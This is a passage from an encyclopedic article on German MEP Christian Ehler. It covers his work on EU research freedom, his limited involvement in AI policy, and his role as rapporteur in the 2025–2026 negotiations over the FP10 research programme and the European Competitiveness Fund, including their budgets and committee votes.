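The other groups' negotiators supported the draft, with reservations. Lina Gálvez Muñoz, a Spanish Social Democrat, said that governments could also threaten researchers' autonomy by changing what they fund. Johan Nissinen, a Swedish member speaking for the conservative ECR group's negotiator, wanted the text to say that freedom of research is important but not absolute. Ehler replied that there was not too much academic freedom and that public and criminal law already limited it. The Parliament's research service presented early findings from a study, which rated academic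 freedom in Europe as relatively high but eroding. The study found no binding European definition of academic freedom and no common way to measure it.

According to Agence Europe's report, nobody in the debate raised national competence, although this is the hardest legal problem. The EU treaty leaves governments responsible for what is taught and how their education systems are organised, and Article 165 rules out harmonising national education laws. The EU has more power over research, where Article 182(5) allows laws to build a common European Research Area. But professors teach and do research in the same universities, so a government can argue that an EU rule on how universities govern themselves is really education law. Ehler's report refers to "freedom of scientific research" rather than academic freedom as a whole, which fits the field where the EU's powers are stronger.

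The full Parliament adopted the request on 17 January 2024. The Commission did not follow it with a separate law on research freedom. Its research department published a study of research freedom in the member states, both in law and in practice, and the Commission planned to cover the subject in a broader European Research Area Act, as SwissCore's *Freedom of scientific research in Europe* explains. Some MEPs still preferred a dedicated law. Science Business reported that Eszter Lakos, a Hungarian member of the EPP Group, called for one in an early plan for the act.

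The Commission proposed the act on 2 December 2026, according to an EFE report in ABC Color, *Bruselas propone blindar la libertad científica* (2026). Maassen and Palmowski (2026) describe its proposed guarantees in *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*. Researchers could choose their own questions and methods and draw conclusions that the authorities dislike. They could also decide when and how to publish, subject to lawful agreements with their funders. Public authorities could not make research questions depend on political approval or punish researchers for lawful public statements about their work. States would have to protect researchers from threats and harassment.

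The proposal also covers universities' autonomy, where the objection about national competence is strongest. Governments could restrict that autonomy only if the public interest required it, and academics would have a meaningful role in the procedures for choosing lines of research. Maassen and Palmowski welcome the text but expect a long legislative process. Maassen led STOA's monitoring study and is therefore not a neutral judge of the proposal.

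The proposed act is a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state, and researchers could invoke it in national courts. That would address the legal part of Ehler's complaint about the Bonn Declaration. The act is still only a proposal, and EU-LIFE's *ERA Act proposal* (2026), a statement by an alliance of research institutes, notes that its publication allows the Parliament and the Council to begin discussing it. The clauses on freedom belong to a larger package on careers, infrastructure and national research plans, and governments could trade them against other parts of it.

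Ehler also wanted to help researchers who had to flee. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU set aside 25 million euros for fellowships, which he called "just a torch in the dark". He asked for a permanent programme open to threatened researchers from anywhere in the world and submitted a pilot project towards it. The EU later funded a pilot fellowship scheme of this kind, while the question of a permanent programme passed to the framework programme that starts in 2028.

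### Artificial intelligence

Ehler himself has said little in public about artificial intelligence. In the 2022 interview about STOA, only the reporter mentions it. When the panel re-elected him in 2024, he said that science advice mattered because "we are regulating several transitions at the same time", but he did not name AI. His statements on competitiveness from these years are about industry and energy. In July 2019 he told Research Professional News (*MEP Christian Ehler knows what to expect from the Parliament's research committee*) that a main issue for the coming year was how EU research could better serve regional development.

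He had no formal role in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It is not among his reports or the files on which Parltrack records amendments by him up to January 2025. He did sign nine amendments to a report the Parliament began in 2015 on civil law rules for robots, and one to a 2020 report that dealt partly with AI for consumers.

Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of Ehler's group, was ITRE's rapporteur on the AI Act. In EuroTech's *Interview with Eva Maydell MEP* (2023), she said that her committee had been the first to add an explicit research exemption to the text, in June 2022. Axel Voss, a German member of the group, led the Parliament's general report on AI, which MEPs adopted in May 2022, according to Science Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). As coordinator, Ehler would have had a say in Maydell's appointment,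 but that is not evidence of his views on the law.

STOA has published far more on the subject, mostly through outside experts who do not speak for the chair. It published a study on AI in healthcare in June 2022, and its European Science-Media Hub returned to the topic in December 2026 with *Can we balance AI innovation in healthcare with data privacy*. STOA also belongs to EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies that issued a report on AI and democracy in 2024. The European Parliament's *AI-related activities*, a page that collects this work, shows that the panel was interested in AI before the 2019 election, well before Ehler became chair.

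## The 2028 to 2034 research programme and the Competitiveness Fund, 2024 to 2026

Ehler won a fifth term in the European election of June 2024. Horizon Europe still had more than three years to run, but the argument had already begun over its successor, the tenth framework programme (FP10), which is to cover 2028 to 2034. Ehler would lead on FP10's main regulation, having been only a shadow rapporteur on the main regulations for the two previous programmes. For most of a year, though, it was unclear whether there would be a separate research programme.

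Two reports to the Commission shaped the debate. In his September 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, recommended 200 billion euros for the research programme, fewer priorities, and management by people with a record in innovation. A group of experts chaired by Manuel Heitor, a former Portuguese science minister, recommended 220 billion euros and new expert councils to guide collaborative research. Ehler took ideas from both reports and used each budget figure at different times.

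### The fear of a merger

From September 2024, people in Brussels speculated that the Commission would absorb research funding into a European Competitiveness Fund (ECF), a new fund for industry and technology. Researchers might then have to compete with companies for money, and the Commission could move funds to whatever seemed urgent. The Commission increased these fears by leaving FP10, the research programme for 2028 to 2034, out of its economic strategy of early 2025, according to Science|Business' *MEPs’ vote reinforces push for a standalone FP10* (2025).

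Ehler responded with an own-initiative report on Horizon Europe and its successor, which ITRE approved on 19 February 2025, according to EERA, an alliance of energy research institutes. In a press release, *Strong signal for an independent FP10*, he warned against a "centrally managed superfund" and urged the Commission to "honour the Treaties". The EU treaty requires a framework programme for research but does not set its size or prevent another fund from influencing its calls, so the legal argument could protect little beyond the programme's existence.

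He also tried to harden the Parliament's position on the long-term budget. He and Niclas Herbst, another German member of the EPP Group, tabled an amendment to the budget committee's report under which the Parliament would "absolutely oppose" any plan for the ECF to take over FP10's role, even in part. The committee adopted a milder version on 23 April 2025, which recalled the treaty's requirement. The report still called the proposed fund "not fit for purpose". It passed by 23 votes to nine, with two abstentions.

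Ehler welcomed the result but thought it had come months too late for the Commission to use. He called this a "missed opportunity" and predicted that MEPs would have to fix the problems during the legislative procedure, which is more complicated.

On 16 July 2025 the European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which kept FP10 as a separate programme under the name Horizon Europe. Ehler later told Science|Business that two weeks before publication the programme "was no longer existing". His campaign was one source of pressure among several. The research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, had already said in April that the EU could have both a standalone FP10 and a competitiveness fund.

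### Two totals for one fund

The ECF would merge 14 existing instruments. Press reports give its size as either about 410 billion euros or about 234 billion, and Science|Business uses both figures in one article. The larger total includes FP10:

234.3 billion (ECF alone) + 175 billion (FP10) = 409.3 billion euros

Adding FP10's budget to the 409 billion would therefore count it twice. The larger figure includes FP10 because the Commission plans to run much of FP10's collaborative research through the ECF's planning, though the two programmes are legally separate.

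The proposed 175 billion euros is up from 95.5 billion for the current programme, which Ehler called the biggest budget jump in the history of the framework programmes. Part of the increase accounts for expected inflation. In 2025 prices, the proposal is worth 154.8 billion euros, according to a table by the Academic Cooperation Association.

### His roles and his position

The Parliament appointed its lead negotiators on 5 November 2025. Ehler became rapporteur for the FP10 regulation, and René Repasi, a German Social Democrat, became rapporteur for the specific programme, on which the Parliament only gives an opinion. Ehler shares the work on the ECF with Dan Nica, who had led on the main Horizon Europe regulation. Ehler therefore negotiates on both FP10 and the ECF, which are linked.

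Ehler told Science|Business after his appointment, "Industrial policy can't drive research because that limits its potential." He wanted research and industry to work together without the Commission dictating the research agenda. His preferred model was something like DARPA, the US defence research agency, whose programme managers have large budgets and the freedom to fund radically new technologies. Such an agency relies on the judgement of a few experts and accepts that many projects will fail.

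He made an exception for some large goals, and expected the institutions to agree on one for quantum technology. His draft on FP10 contains another exception, a "favourable regime" in evaluation for research proposals linked to the net-zero industry valleys, which he had helped to create in the Net-Zero Industry Act. This would let industrial policy influence the choice of research projects, though only in a limited field.

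Ehler was "relatively sceptical" about mixing civilian and military research. He thought defence research belonged mainly in the European Defence Fund and that Horizon Europe should not be "militarised", but he did not want to exclude basic research merely because it might have a military use.

### From two expert councils to one

ITRE held its first exchange of views on the proposal on 28 January 2026. Ehler called the text "unfinished", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to separate Horizon Europe framework programme from European Competitiveness Fund*. He presented his amendments on 13 March in his *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026).

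Most of the dispute concerns Pillar II, the part of the programme that funds collaborative research. Ehler proposed that small teams of full-time experts, instead of the Commission's staff, write the calls for proposals and stay with the chosen projects until they ended. The Commission and the committees of national officials would still set the broad themes and the budget for each.

Two councils would oversee the teams, one for industrial competitiveness and technology and the other for societal challenges. Members would serve for five years, and each broad theme would have a team of four to six specialists from universities or industry, according to *European Parliament draft reports on FP10 back expert-led governance, ERC/EIC independence* (Zilli and Lazarovici, 2026). The idea for the councils came from Heitor's report. Ehler justified the arrangement by arguing that research funding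 works best at arm's length from the executive, which is why national governments have funding agencies.

Marc Lemaître, who heads the Commission's research department, objected to the councils when he met the committee on 24 March, saying they would add complexity, make coordination costly and undermine the Commission's powers to implement the programme. He proposed instead an observatory of emerging technologies, a board of stakeholders in the ECF and "thematic platforms" (Zilli and Lazarovici, 2026, *EU Commission's R&I chief pushes back against Parliament proposal for FP10*).

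Lemaître's point about powers has a legal basis, because the treaty makes the Commission responsible for implementing the EU budget. Ehler had tried to address it in his draft by leaving public authorities in "full control over funding allocation". There is also a precedent in the European Research Council (ERC), where independent scientists set the strategy and the Commission remains legally responsible. But ERC applicants choose their own subjects, whereas Pillar II has to turn political priorities into specific calls, which makes it harder to separate choosing a priority from carrying it out.

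The committee's text of 10 November provides for one council of at least 30 independent experts from science, industry and civil society. According to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026), it would advise on priorities, partnership topics and the allocation of money, and would "help draft calls". Having a single council partly addresses the complaint about complexity and avoids disputes over which of two councils handles a subject such as energy. The new text also seems to give the experts less power than the draft, in which their teams wrote the calls. Lemaître's objections probably contributed to both changes, though a committee compromise also has to satisfy the other political groups.

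### Separate work programmes and "pathway actions"

The Commission wanted to put the competitiveness part of Pillar II in the ECF's work programmes, so that one plan would cover a technology from research to manufacturing. Ehler asked for a separate Horizon Europe work programme under its own committees of national officials. These committees would have to coordinate with the ECF's and could meet jointly with them.

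His main argument concerned "incumbency bias", the risk that established companies that help to set research priorities will favour improvements to what they already sell over inventions that could replace it. He used the work of Philippe Aghion, a Nobel laureate in economics, to argue against part of Draghi's plan as well as the Commission's.

Horizon Europe's work programmes would run for three years instead of two, with the last year overlapping the first year of the next programme. Experts could propose calls throughout that time, and applicants would not face a gap between programmes. The draft is inconsistent about how work programmes would be adopted. One recital leaves this to the committees of national officials, while another makes the programmes delegated acts, which the Parliament can veto.

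If the research programme was to stay separate, Ehler needed another way to link it to the ECF. In April, Ehler and Nica's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2026) proposed "Horizon Europe Pathway Actions", ECF grants for putting the results of Horizon Europe projects to use. For example, a consortium that had developed a new battery material with a research grant could apply for a pathway grant to scale up production, license the material or have it included in a technical standard. The independent experts advising on Horizon Europe would define the calls for these grants.

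Pillar II would also have the same thematic divisions as the ECF, so that results in a given field could move to a clearly matching part of the fund. Industrial priorities would still influence the choice of themes, but the drafts are intended mainly to keep them out of the design of individual calls.

The research community liked the general direction but differed on the details. The European University Association welcomed the March drafts, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Stakeholders react to EP's draft reports on Horizon Europe 2028+* (2026). Separate work programmes had a mixed reception. Louise Drogoul of the university association Cesaer told Science|Business that pathway actions could provide a better bridge to the market but must not become a "back door" for changing Pillar II. She also saw a risk of more complexity. Joep Roet of the Netherlands House for Education and Research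 supported letting researchers work first and then scaling up promising results.

BusinessEurope preferred the Commission's integrated work programme and said the pathway actions needed more analysis. Ehler replied to the concern about complexity by saying that separate instruments with clear purposes would be "much simpler for applicants" than the Commission's vaguely defined options.

He is probably right about a single application, since a research team would know which grant to seek. But a company that needs funding for research and deployment at the same time would have to deal with two programmes. Ehler described the link as a "simple funnel", but his own ECF draft keeps the Commission's statement that innovation "is not linear" and that ideas can arise at any stage.

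Some of the praise came from organisations that had helped with the drafts. Johannes Jarlebring of the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies called the ECF report "bold and well-elaborated", and his institute is the first entry in Ehler's declaration of outside input. But the declaration has well over 100 entries, including BusinessEurope, which disagreed with Ehler on the central point.

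The Brussels Times did not mention the separate work programmes or the pathway actions in its reports on the November votes. The EPP Group's *Parliament delivers on Draghi with €200bn Research Programme* (2026) describes FP10 as "tightly connected" to the new fund, but the Commission and Ehler each use that phrase for their own version of the link.

### Defence research in the ECF

The Commission wanted the European Innovation Council to support defence and dual-use start-ups through a "DARPA-like" approach. Ehler kept the approach but removed the reference to defence and changed the name to "ARPA". The programme managers would have senior, autonomous posts within the Commission, so that they could take risks and build their own portfolios.

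All defence research would go to the ECF. This fits Ehler's earlier preference for the European Defence Fund, which the ECF would absorb. The Commission had proposed a defence research programme within the ECF but given little detail. Ehler and Nica divided it into three parts and set aside 13 billion euros for defence research and innovation. The first part would support risky early research under programme managers, the second would invest in defence start-ups, and the third would fund joint applied research on capabilities that governments had agreed they needed.

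The committee kept all three parts in November, so this demand changed less than his plan for the councils. Under the April draft, researchers would not need to work on weapons to receive a Horizon Europe grant, but the ECF could pay to adapt the results of their civilian projects for defence, including for weapons.

### The budget and the law's division

In his March draft, Ehler asked for 220 billion euros, the same figure as Heitor. On 15 April the budget committee chose 200 billion for FP10 in its report on the EU's next long-term budget, according to Science|Business. The full Parliament adopted that report on 28 April by 370 votes to 201, with 84 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *EU long-term budget* (2026). ITRE also used the 200 billion figure for FP10 in November.

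ITRE also brought the ECF figure close to the budget committee's, raising it from the 257.7 billion euros Ehler and Nica had asked for to 264.35 billion. It therefore most likely made both changes to be consistent with the Parliament's overall budget position. A separate, higher demand for research would have been hard to defend against governments already reluctant to spend more.

After the vote, Ehler cited Draghi's report instead of Heitor's to justify the €200 billion. The sum is 14 per cent more than the Commission proposed, a much smaller increase than he had sought in 2018.

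| | Commission, July 2025 | Drafts, March and April 2026 | Committee, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP10 budget | €175 billion | €220 billion | €200 billion |
| ECF budget, without FP10 | €234.3 billion | €257.7 billion | €264.35 billion |
| Expert bodies for Pillar II | No dedicated council | Two councils with expert teams | One council of at least 30 experts |
| Defence research | A programme in the ECF, with few details | Three parts in the ECF | Three parts in the ECF |
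| ECF flexibility reserve | None specified | €16 billion | €10.11 billion |

The committee also kept several smaller proposals from the March draft, including fast-track schemes for research and innovation and a support programme for researchers at risk, which Ehler had sought since 2022. According to ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE Committee presents draft reports on FP10 proposal* (2026), the fast track for innovation would be a permanently open call for applied projects. The committee also demanded strong budget guarantees for the ERC and the European Innovation Council.

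The draft contained a less visible attempt to recover power for the Parliament by moving all or part of seven articles from the specific programme into the main regulation. Ehler argued that the important choices belong in the regulation because the treaty gives the specific programme only an implementing role. The Parliament can veto the regulation but not the specific programme, so it would gain a veto over any provisions that moved.

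### The votes of November 2026

ITRE adopted its position on the FP10 regulation on 10 November by 67 votes to one, with 18 abstentions. It approved Repasi's text by 66 to one, with 19 abstentions. It also voted to open negotiations on the regulation by 65 to 18, with two abstentions, though most of the members who opposed the talks had not opposed the text itself.

The ECF was more divisive. The committee adopted its position by 61 votes to 13, with 12 abstentions, and agreed to open negotiations by 56 to 26, with four abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back €30b budget increase to tackle EU’s critical energy and defence* (2026).

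The Parliament expected to announce the ECF mandate at its session of 23 to 26 November, while the report on the FP10 vote mentioned only a future session. It is unclear whether either mandate took effect that week. BILL's *Horizon Europe framework programme for research and innovation 2028–2034* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, shows the FP10 file reaching the plenary stage on 13 November. Neither file is among the highlights in European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). But a committee's mandate can take effect without a plenary vote if too few members request one after the announcement, so its absence from the highlights is only weak evidence that it did not take effect.

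The Council had agreed a partial position on FP10 by late June. The Council supports close links with the ECF and wants national governments to have more say over strategic priorities, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council agrees its position on Horizon Europe 2028-2034* (2026). It would also let FP10 support dual-use and limited defence-related work, which conflicts with Ehler's plan to keep defence research in the ECF. His councils face competition from the Commission, which wants to keep control of the calls, and from national governments, which want more control of the priorities. The governments' demand is easier to reconcile with his draft, which already left the broad themes to public authorities.

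The Council's position leaves out the programme's funding, which depends on negotiations over the EU's whole budget for 2028 to 2034. Ehler had told Science|Business that finance ministers tend to see the research programme as a possible reserve for national budgets. In *European Parliament prepares FP10 budget fight*, Science|Business expected governments to resist a large increase in EU spending, even though they praise research.

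EU Matrix, a Brussels research firm, ranked Ehler the sixth most influential MEP in 2026. Its index is meant to measure how much members can shape EU policy, and gives weight to their posts and legislative work. Ehler leads on FP10, shares the lead on the ECF and coordinates the largest group in ITRE, so his high rank is unsurprising, but neither proposal has become law.
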